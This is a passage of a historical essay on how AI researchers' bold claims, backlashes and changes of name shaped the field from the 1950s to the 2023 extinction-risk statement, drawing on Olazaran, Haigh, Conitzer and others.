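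Simon seems to have believed the predictions. In early 1956 he told his students, who were in no position to fund his work, that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". In a 1998 email, he was still referring people to the 1958 article for the reasons behind the predictions. Newell and Simon also avoided McCarthy's bold name, "artificial intelligence", for some years and called their work "complex information processing". Their choice of such a cautious label alongside such bold forecasts is hard to explain if they were tailoring everything to impress.

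### The perceptron

The perceptron was an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Navy. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed its history from documents and interviews with people who had worked on, funded or attacked it.

The Navy presented the project to the press in July 1958. A simulated perceptron classified 100 squares, each at a random place on the left or right of its field of view, and got the side right 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told reporters that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a difficult one. The perceptron treated two shapes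 as alike if they covered much the same area of its artificial retina, so it could not have distinguished squares from triangles if both had appeared at random positions.

Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". That was only partly fair, since in 1959 he himself called the perceptron "capable of having original ideas". But he was candid in his technical work. He acknowledged the overlap problem in 1958, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. The Navy also wanted publicity. Marshall Yovits, who managed its grant, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep its public support.

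One unnamed scientist of the period remembered Rosenblatt as "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Rosenblatt's chief opponent was Minsky, a former classmate at the Bronx High School of Science. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself but now favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. He and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years working out what perceptrons could not do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their proofs applied to networks with a single adjustable layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to deeper networks would be "sterile".

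Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that "some hostility" was behind the research, and that he and Minsky had been partly driven by seeing funding go to misguided uses of neural networks. He said most of their motivation was scientific, and pointed out that more than half the book described things perceptrons could do.

Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran argued in a later article that this "official" interpretation arose from the growth of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. If its only rival had been refuted, symbolic AI was the way to do AI. Newell and Simon used this argument openly in 1976, when they listed the absence of "specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own theory of intelligence. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which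 has two sentences on learning programs that start from a random network and says that none had met with "any degree of success".

Olazaran argues persuasively that the proofs about one layer did not justify giving up on several, but he is less persuasive about why neural networks lost. He follows a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the result of winning a controversy and never as the cause, so his method rules out the possibility that networks lost because they did not work well enough. Yet his own interviews suggest that this is what happened. Charles Rosen's group at SRI and Bernard Widrow at Stanford had both left neural networks before *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosen's group, which included Nilsson, never found a way to train more than one layer and turned to robotics around 1966. Widrow grew frustrated with networks and applied his learning method to antennas, with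 great success.

Marvin Denicoff, who was at the Navy's research office throughout the 1960s, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract large sums well before the book came out because "he wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications. This differs from the usual account, in which Rosenblatt lost his funding because he promised too much. Money for American science was also growing more slowly from about 1965, and an amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to have direct military relevance. A colleague at Cornell said that Rosenblatt's grants then "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

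Symbolic AI had embarrassing press too. In 1970 Life magazine ran an article on Shakey, the robot that Rosen's group had built after giving up neural networks. It quoted Minsky saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied the quotations. Rosen told Olazaran that the article contained "a lot of rubbish" but had brought the group "a lot of notoriety", and Olazaran thinks it helped them get funding. Both camps therefore had wild claims in print under their leaders' names, but only the neural network camp's claims are remembered as the reason it failed.

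### The respectable part of AI

By the late 1970s AI had lost some of its standing within computer science. Four of its founders had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in the award's first ten years, but after Newell and Simon shared it in 1975 no AI researcher won for 19 years. Nine theoretical computer scientists, whose results were mathematical proofs, won in that time.

Edsger Dijkstra, an earlier winner, drew the same line between good and bad AI. When Nilsson asked for his opinion of the field, Dijkstra (1981) replied in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson* that automatic theorem proving was "a respectable branch of AI". He called the effort honest and a formal proof a result of "undeniable solidity". He had little good to say about the rest. He argued that work on recognition and game-playing had not taught people to use their minds better, and that describing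 machines in human terms had only added to the confusion. He had never thought to count AI, "in all its softness", as part of computing science.

Dijkstra's standard has an obvious merit, since a proof can be checked, unlike a claim that a program is a step towards general intelligence. But it led him to underrate some useful work. He expected "very little of significance beyond AI itself" from attempts to improve search heuristics, the rules of thumb that tell a program which possibilities to try first. Nilsson and two SRI colleagues had published such a method in 1968, to plan Shakey's route across a room. Their algorithm, A*, was closely related to an earlier one by Dijkstra and soon became a standard way of finding routes.

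### ALPAC and Lighthill

Machine translation lost its backers first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to investigate its progress. The panel's 1966 report was damning, and American funding dried up. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh attributes such collapses partly to AI's reliance on a handful of sponsors. Translation was also unusually vulnerable because sponsors could compare the machine's output with a human translator's.

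In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, gave Britain's Science Research Council a damaging report on AI. Accounts of his assignment differ. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the council wanted help in deciding which requests for support to grant. Haigh writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the leading British centre. If Haigh is right, the report is poor evidence that a neutral judge found AI's promises unfulfilled.

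Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He approved of practical work on automation and of computer models that helped biologists and psychologists study the brain. He opposed the ambitious work in between, much of it on robots, which was supposed to unite the other two in a general science of machine intelligence. McCarthy debated him on the BBC and asked why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence after 100. By McCarthy's account, Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence, but the BBC left this out of the broadcast.

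The historian Jon Agar, whose reading Haigh adopts, argues that a blurring of categories both helped AI win funding and left it vulnerable to Lighthill's criticism. A program that stacks toy blocks is a small achievement, but if it is described as a step towards general intelligence, it can attract money meant for that goal. A critic can then ask how stacking blocks connects to the goal, and if nobody has a good answer, the whole research programme looks hollow and the real achievement counts for little. In a lecture titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh makes the related point that the AI brand could be used to justify even a modest project as progress towards a grand promise.

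Papert, himself an AI researcher, described the same habit. He wrote that sponsors favored claims that their investment would "bear fruits beyond the immediate product", and that this encouraged researchers to look for mechanisms that would explain all intelligence. He thought the habit also explained why neural networks fell out of favor. In his account, researchers judged every mechanism as universally good or universally bad, so they took a proof that one kind of network could not do certain tasks as evidence against all neural networks.

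### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, which popular histories usually date from 1974 to 1980 and blame on Lighthill's report, never happened. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

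Haigh suggests that accounts of the AI winter reflect the experience of the famous laboratories. Any slowdown in ARPA's spending would have hit MIT, Stanford and a few others hardest, and their researchers and graduates gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, many smaller groups elsewhere were starting AI research.

A defender of the standard account can reply that membership measures interest rather than funding. Joining a society costs little, and a field can gain students while its largest projects lose their grants. Olazaran mentions cuts to British AI funding after Lighthill's report, mainly in robotics, and later cuts in the United States that affected Shakey. McCarthy, who disliked the report, agreed that it began a "dry period" in Britain. Haigh has no series of funding figures to counter this evidence.

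The membership figures rule out a general loss of interest, so the backlash of the 1970s was probably narrower than its reputation suggests. It is also unclear how much of the backlash was a response to overclaiming. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance. The ban would have hurt a basic research group at MIT even if nobody there had made a forecast.

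### Expert systems

The next boom began with a narrower promise. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Simon, developed expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, ran them on test cases and asked the specialist about the mistakes. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a highly skilled professional. Promoters often presented expert systems as a less controversial alternative to artificial intelligence.

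Advocates of expert systems had some evidence for their claims. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a system called XCON for the computer maker DEC, which turned customers' requirements into specifications for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated the story of XCON's success, but advocates overclaimed by treating this one well-chosen case as typical.

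Governments supplied much of the money. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year, $850 million programme in advanced computing. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in making televisions and motorcycles. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its officials promised Congress direct military applications, including self-driving vehicles. Planners assumed that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers became faster.

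Some researchers publicly warned of trouble. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the designer of XCON) introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. In his worst case, the vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every startup would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, but he described it as unlikely.

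Most of it happened within about five years. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, though it had also funded work at Carnegie Mellon that later self-driving research built on. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 even DEC, the great success story, had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules. Few other companies could afford that, and the market shrank. Many researchers did change the names of their projects.

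McDermott's warning is evidence that the pursuit of respectability does not silence everyone during a boom. A well-placed insider told the field's largest gathering that its promises were too big. The warning had little visible effect on the startups, the sponsors or the companies that were hiring anyone with a few months' experience in AI.

### Who paid

Overclaiming carried no reliable penalty, and the researchers who did the most of it generally did not suffer the most. Simon and Newell received the Turing Award in 1975, eight years after the deadline they had set for a computer to become chess champion. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies and won the award in 1994, when expert systems were already out of fashion. The awards were given for research, not forecasts, so they do not show that exaggeration was rewarded, only that it did not keep researchers from receiving the field's highest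 honour.

Much of the backlash fell on researchers who had not made the bold claims. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1994 and 2010, a gap that affected a generation who had made none of the early promises. Rosen's group at SRI needed up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund its robot, partly because officials who disliked perceptrons knew that the group had worked on similar machines. Rosenblatt is the main example of a researcher who made bold claims and lost his own funding, but his case has several other explanations. Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh may be another example, but Haigh calls it controversial without saying that its promises were to blame.

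The simple model of claim size in the previous section assumed that researchers bear the harm of seeming wild themselves. If the speaker gets the reward and later colleagues bear most of the harm, the speaker will overclaim even when the field as a whole loses by it. McDermott's panel tried to make researchers think about the shared harm, but it had no way to make any of them bear it.

Bold claims did not always bring a backlash. Haigh points out that people had always sold computers with futuristic hype, and that technical forecasts from the same era about graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually came true. Relational databases started out much as expert systems did, with disputed ideas, university prototypes and startups. They became standard in business, and Oracle, which sold them, is among the most successful companies in the world. Backlash seems to have depended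 less on how bold a claim was than on whether the product worked.

### How far the record can be trusted

This section draws on only a handful of cases, which historians chose because something dramatic happened. Nobody has systematically compared them with research groups that promised little, so it is impossible to say whether more modest claims would have attracted less funding or sustained it for longer. Widrow did well with a practical method and modest claims about it, but his is only one case.

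Much of the testimony comes from the winners at a few elite laboratories, and was often given decades later. McCarthy remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the archive's figure is $13,500. That error is harmless, but memories of motives are harder to check and more likely to change. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favour, Minsky said that *Perceptrons* had "put a stop" to papers on the subject. By 1988 neural networks were fashionable again, and Papert admitted some hostility but said that he and Minsky had seen their work as a way to understand perceptrons, not to kill them off.

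McCarthy complained that sociologists of AI attributed motives to people they had never interviewed. He recommended looking at old grant proposals, referees' reports and the memoranda in which agencies explained their decisions. The foundation's 1955 letter is one such document, and it shows that the sponsor was wary of the new field but gave it a little money anyway. Comparable papers from ARPA would show whether its officials believed the forecasts or ignored them.

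Nearly all of these claims were also about what machines would be able to do. Simon, Rosenblatt and Feigenbaum promised useful inventions, so their careers are a poor guide to what happens to a scientist who warns that the inventions will be dangerous.

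## Retreat and renaming, 1987 to the early 2010s

After the market for expert systems collapsed, startups could no longer raise money with big promises about AI, and development groups inside companies could no longer expect the name "AI" to bring them resources or respect. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. After Feigenbaum's Turing Award, nobody won the award for work in AI until Judea Pearl of the University of California in 2011.

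Both measures depend on what counts as AI. Two general meetings dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. One of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, started in 1987, just as the slump began, and eventually grew much larger than the general meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The 2010 Turing Award went to Leslie Valiant, partly for a mathematical theory of machine learning, which counts as AI under a broad definition. Turing Awards also tend to come decades after the work. Pearl published his main book in 1988, and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award for work done largely during the lean years. The gap in awards is therefore evidence of AI's low standing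 at the time, but not of poor research.

Universities changed less than companies did. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other subjects. Professors with tenure could carry on much as before. But grants became harder to get, which meant fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and gave students good reason to choose thesis topics outside AI.

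### New names and new methods

Some researchers stopped calling their work AI. Alan Mackworth, then president of AAAI, recalled that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers" (Boyd, 2005, *Winning car needs no driver*, Knight Ridder newspapers). He said the field was coming back because it had become better at science. A president of AAAI would be expected to say that, so his admission of embarrassment, which didn't flatter the field, is more credible. But embarrassment may not explain all the new names. Some came with new methods, and others were used by people who had never called their work AI.

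"Business logic" comes closest to a pure change of name. In the 1990s companies sold the basic idea behind expert systems under this name as they moved to spread their software over many computers. The new name implied less and was probably more accurate, because a rule for handling a customer's order does not require a theory of intelligence.

"Pattern recognition", by contrast, was an old name with its own community. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers already identified with pattern recognition or machine learning in the 1950s and 1960s. They did much of their work in engineering schools. At Manchester University, where Haigh was a student in the 1990s, the neural network specialists had trained in electrical engineering and physics. An engineer with that background who avoided the term AI in 1995 was not disguising their work.

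"Machine learning" is harder to classify. It too dates from the 1950s, and it covers programs that improve with data, whereas the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s made no use of statistics. But until recently, neural network researchers were also more likely to promote their work as machine learning than as AI. Haigh attributes this to the stigma the AI winter had left on the term "AI" and to symbolic AI's dominance of groups such as AAAI, which made neural network specialists more comfortable elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few accepted. They may have thought the AI name would harm them, or they may equally have seen no reason to join a community that had spent twenty years ignoring them.

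Hinton used "deep learning" as a technical name for neural networks with many layers between input and output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized a way to train such networks, a problem Rosen's group had failed to solve. The method, called back-propagation, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how each connection should change. Both Hinton's name for the field and much of what his group could do were new.

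Speech recognition shows how loosely the AI label was tied to any method. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech programme as AI, but IBM did not see its own speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, that way. Jelinek's group gave up encoding grammar rules and instead estimated how likely one word was to follow another, using a huge collection of text that included 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust defence. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. The AI winter cannot explain IBM's choice of label, because the work began well before it. Around 2005 IBM started another large language project, Watson, which answered quiz questions by finding statistically similar phrases in millions of documents. IBM presented Watson as AI, and in 2011 it beat the human champions of *Jeopardy!*. This resembles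 the change of description that Gieryn's theory predicts, but the roughly thirty years between the projects may also explain it.

Many researchers changed their methods but kept the name "artificial intelligence." Pearl developed Bayesian networks as a new foundation for AI. They link uncertain beliefs to observations and update the probabilities as new data arrive. They had a prominent place in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. The stigma attached to the name can't have been strong enough to keep it off the cover of the field's main textbook.

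Researchers who avoided one discredited term could still make bold claims under another. In the 1990s, some of the exciting language moved to "genetic algorithms", which try out many candidate solutions, recombine the better ones and repeat. Haigh describes them as "in essence, an iterative optimization approach" that gained excitement from the vocabulary of biology. The ecologist Tom Ray claimed that competing programs in his simulation, Tierra, evolved according to the same patterns as living populations.

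The renaming probably made AI look less capable to outsiders than it was. Boyd reported a common complaint among AI experts that people stop regarding a project as AI once it succeeds. In 1996 NCR built a neural network from Bell Labs into its commercial machines for reading cheques, and by the end of the decade home computers could take dictation. Even if the makers described each product accurately, under whatever name they chose, a newspaper reader who looked only for news of "AI" would have underestimated progress.

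### Ambition under a separate name

Rodney Brooks, an MIT robot builder who later ran the institute's AI laboratory, complained in a 1991 paper that nobody talked any more about "replicating the full gamut of human intelligence" and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" instead. A later history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes the rest of the passage, in which Brooks wrote that the "dreamers still in the field" felt that all the pieces would eventually fall into place and produce truly intelligent systems. If he was right, some researchers still held the old hope but no longer talked about it.

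Brooks, the best-known critic of the retreat, had a rival programme to promote, so he was hardly neutral about other researchers' work. He also didn't call for a return to the old promises. He thought human-level intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood for researchers to divide it into the right pieces yet. Shakey had built a model of its surroundings, planned a route within the model and then tried to follow the plan. Brooks wanted to start with something closer to an insect, which has a tiny brain and moves fluently by reacting directly to the world. He made his name with modest machines, and by the early 2000s a company he had founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

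Researchers who still wanted to build a general intelligence also adopted a new name. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, recalled its origin in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Ben Goertzel, a former colleague, wanted to write a book about the old vision of thinking machines at a time when a typical system did only one task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg suggested adding "general" to the field's name. They later discovered that another author had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the subject, reports that many AGI researchers consider AGI simply the original AI, with the G added to distinguish it from the specialized work that had taken over the name. This was boundary-work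 by outsiders, who claimed the founders' goal for themselves and cast the mainstream's goal as a lesser one.

*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's introduction to a 2006 book, noted that work on AGI had "gotten a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, while no known science rules out AGI. They also acknowledged that few researchers worked on AGI "due to the demonstrated difficulty of the problem", and that none of the approaches in the book had yet been "terribly successful".

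On his company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), Legg said that the idea of AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. Several times, people in the field had rolled their eyes at him and walked away, and some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. He added that powerful AGI did seem very far away at the time.

Those who wanted to discuss it often did so outside the usual academic settings. On Halloween 2009, Legg spoke on "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British group interested in using technology to enhance humans. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the talk, which ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. Wang records that AGI researchers started their own conference series in 2008 and their own journal in 2009 because mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept their view. In separate venues they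 could speak freely, but other computer scientists had less chance to hear the argument or answer it.

### Four written answers about risk

Around 2012, an interviewer from an online community concerned with the dangers of AI emailed experts to find out how seriously academics took those dangers. Nilsson, by then retired, replied that "human-level" was too vague, and instead estimated when AI would be able to do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also thought it 50 per cent likely that such a system could raise itself to massively superhuman intelligence within days, and 90 per cent likely within five years.

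When asked, he put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI this century at 0.01 per cent, and he considered nuclear terrorism and global warming greater threats. But he said that awareness of AI risk was "not as high as it should be", and that work on making AI safe should begin at once with a little more money and expand greatly as AGI came closer.

Fear of looking foolish does not explain these answers well. A researcher who wanted to sound sober would not have given even odds to an explosion of machine intelligence within days. Nilsson had already complained about the field's concern for respectability, and at the end of his career he had little need to please referees. He probably believed his low figure for extinction. His case shows that someone could expect very powerful AI, speak openly about it and still not be much alarmed.

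Three other computer scientists answered the same questions. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina was surprised that people were not more concerned, but he was not worried himself because the remaining problems in AI seemed so difficult. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how computers represent knowledge, said there was little concern because the technology was "well behind what was predicted in the past". Peter Bentley of University College London called the discussion "a little silly" and said that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than an AI.

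If Levesque was right, the broken promises of the 1960s and 1980s made researchers slow to worry about powerful AI as well as slow to promise it. Those failures were a fair reason to doubt that such a system would arrive soon, but they had no bearing on how dangerous it would be once somebody built it. Bentley ridiculed talk of a takeover by comparing it to the movies, but he also argued that AI had not produced anything as clever as a frog, and that the real danger was people relying on a stupid machine.

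These were the people who chose to reply, and Minsky, the first person the interviewer wrote to, never did. Ridicule could also come from the community. One expert who took part in the project read its members' comments on his answers and remarked, "they think I'm an idiot".

### Stigma or realism

Stigma may have kept researchers from saying what they thought about human-level AI during these years, or they may have said little because their systems could do little.

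Mackworth described the stigma in 2005, and Pennachin and Goertzel did in 2006, so Legg did not invent it in hindsight after AGI became fashionable. It is less clear what the stigma kept researchers from saying. A researcher could avoid an embarrassing job title, or call a speech recognizer "machine learning", without hiding any forecast about, say, 2050. Brooks's remark about the dreamers is the nearest thing to evidence that private hopes differed from public talk, but he did not say how many dreamers there were.

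The case for realism rests on how little the machines could do. Back-propagation's first high-profile success was recognizing handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Cyc, begun in the mid-1980s, tried to give a computer common sense by writing it down in formal logic. This took so much labour that, in Pennachin and Goertzel's judgement, the project soon drifted away from general intelligence. They saw a similar retreat in Soar, Newell's attempt at a unified model of the mind. In 2005 Minsky told AAAI's annual meeting that no program was as resourceful as a two-year-old. The evidence supported anyone who told the public in 1999 that human-level AI was not close, and nothing in the following twenty years proved them wrong.

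The evidence did not support treating AGI as absurd. It was reasonable to forecast that AGI would not arrive soon, but the comparison with perpetual motion implied that it was impossible, which nobody had shown. The comparison may also have discouraged worthwhile research, since a possibility thirty years away can still deserve some study. By about 2009 the field's low opinion of neural networks was also out of date. That summer Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a transcription system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. Most of the field took notice only in 2012, when AlexNet, a network built by Hinton and two of his students, easily won a major image recognition competition.

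The timing of the return to bold talk about AI does not show whether stigma or realism had been the main cause of the silence, because funding and results improved together. Stigma would explain a return when the rewards changed, and realism would explain one when results improved. Wang dates the change to roughly 2004 to 2007, when human-level AI became "less taboo (though still far from popular)". Goertzel (2007) likewise noted recent workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream AI conferences. This was well before AlexNet, and no general system had succeeded in the meantime, but specialized systems had improved a great deal. In October 2005 a driverless Volkswagen from Stanford won a 132-mile race across the desert. That same year the US National Science Foundation asked AI researchers for "robust intelligence" systems that could assess their surroundings, make plans and learn from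 experience.

By then a respected scientist could endorse an extreme forecast in a newspaper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machine intelligence might equal or surpass that of all humanity combined by 2045, and Mackworth, while president of the field's main American society, told Boyd that he saw no reason "why we can't achieve that". But bold claims could still draw public scorn. In March 2005 newspapers across the United States announced a new company that planned to reach human-level AI through neuroscience. The computer scientist Peter Kassan responded in Skeptic magazine with *A.I. Gone Awry*, a long critique that called the whole quest "futile".

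The most widely circulated memories of the stigma come from people who did well afterwards. Legg became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, where, according to TIME, he would test job applicants' reactions by talking about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be. Few interviewers seek out researchers who were just as confident around 2006 and built nothing that lasted. Pennachin and Goertzel, for example, gave approaches like their own system, Novamente, "an excellent chance of making it to the AGI finish line". Novamente did not reach AGI, and a colleague who dismissed that claim was right. Even Legg's story about the job applicants has two explanations. Between the snub and the application, neural networks had started to win competitions, and DeepMind had become a prestigious place to work.

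## Published disputes over whether advanced AI risk is a serious subject

In 2008, the year AGI researchers started their own conference series, the president of AAAI convened a panel of leading AI researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. Over the next fifteen years, well-known researchers repeatedly signed public statements about the dangers of advanced AI. These statements show which concerns researchers would raise with colleagues, reporters and governments, and which they left for others to raise.

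### The AAAI panel of 2009

AAAI asked a panel chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about AI. In an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panelists doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panelists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman associated such ideas with futurists, popular novels and films. They did not mention that a statistician, I. J. Good, had proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965.

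The panel conceded that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. It also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report contains little of that explanation. Horvitz and Selman came closest when they compared AI with genetic engineering in 1975, when biologists had recently halted some experiments and urgently needed to agree on precautions. AI had advanced so gradually that its own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Although the panel was ready to reassure the public, some of its members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, which would help people judge how likely one was.

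The panel responded differently to a more familiar danger, which another subgroup considered: malicious software that could learn about its victims over a long period and then act in secret. The panelists knew of no such attacks, but they favoured research on defences before any evidence appeared. Computer viruses already existed, so this danger required much less speculation than an intelligence explosion.

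David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on loss of control, did not share the general comfort. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper article in which he called it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves, and said this could create an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Asked about the panel's report, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss the possibility of such a chain reaction within a few decades. McAllester stated his opinion openly, so this was not preference falsification, but someone who read only the report would not have known his view.

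About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman's main explanation was that machines were finally starting to see and hear, after more than fifty years of failure. If he was right, these researchers were responding to results, as sincere skeptics would.

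### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 more than 70 researchers signed a letter calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), cited the AAAI panel as a precedent and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty, but referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

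Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time AAAI's magazine printed it. The early signatories included Horvitz, Selman, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president. They also included two of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity: Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The letter's mild wording allowed people with very different fears to sign it, so their signatures showed only that they supported safety research.

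Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that year that AI doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", though they added that much work remained. A user of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, posted the remark under a headline that others found misleading, and the thread is now called *(misleading title removed)*. One of those who objected pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz had been the second and third people to sign the letter. Their remark is compatible with signing it. Dietterich mainly worried that complex algorithms would fail in self-driving cars or weapons, and someone can want safety research for that reason without expecting machines to turn on humanity.

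### Bostrom at the 2016 AAAI conference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that people may soon build AI that broadly exceeds human abilities and should prepare for it now. He spoke at AAAI's 2016 conference, and Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Bostrom was the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Conitzer saw colleagues complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others called for open minds, but Conitzer saw none endorse Bostrom's ideas.

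On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Dietterich doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this was an excellent point but added that it "cuts both ways", because there are surely also risks nobody has noticed yet.

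Etzioni and Vardi had both signed the 2015 letter. They could accept research on "pitfalls" and still object to a philosopher's argument about superintelligence. Later in 2016 Etzioni published an article that quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and Etzioni apologized for the quotation. He held to his main point, that "as scientists" they should judge claims about AI risk by data.

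Conitzer attributed the field's reluctance partly to its wish for respect. After AI's early promises failed, its researchers had "fought very hard" to make it a respected discipline, and had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science. He also gave reasons unrelated to reputation. Researchers thought superintelligence still required several missing components. They had seen a machine win at chess through special-purpose methods that did little for the rest of AI, and they expected the same of other successes. They also knew how badly the field had misjudged deep learning, so they distrusted any forecast for the end of the century.

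Conitzer was well placed to describe his colleagues, though he had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Researchers also had a financial reason to resent the warnings. During the conference, someone at another scientific meeting proposed devoting 10 per cent of the AI research budget to AI's effects on society. Conitzer expected this would not endear the people raising concerns to researchers already short of funds.

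### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio, the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and neither had LeCun, who led AI research there and had signed the 2015 letter.

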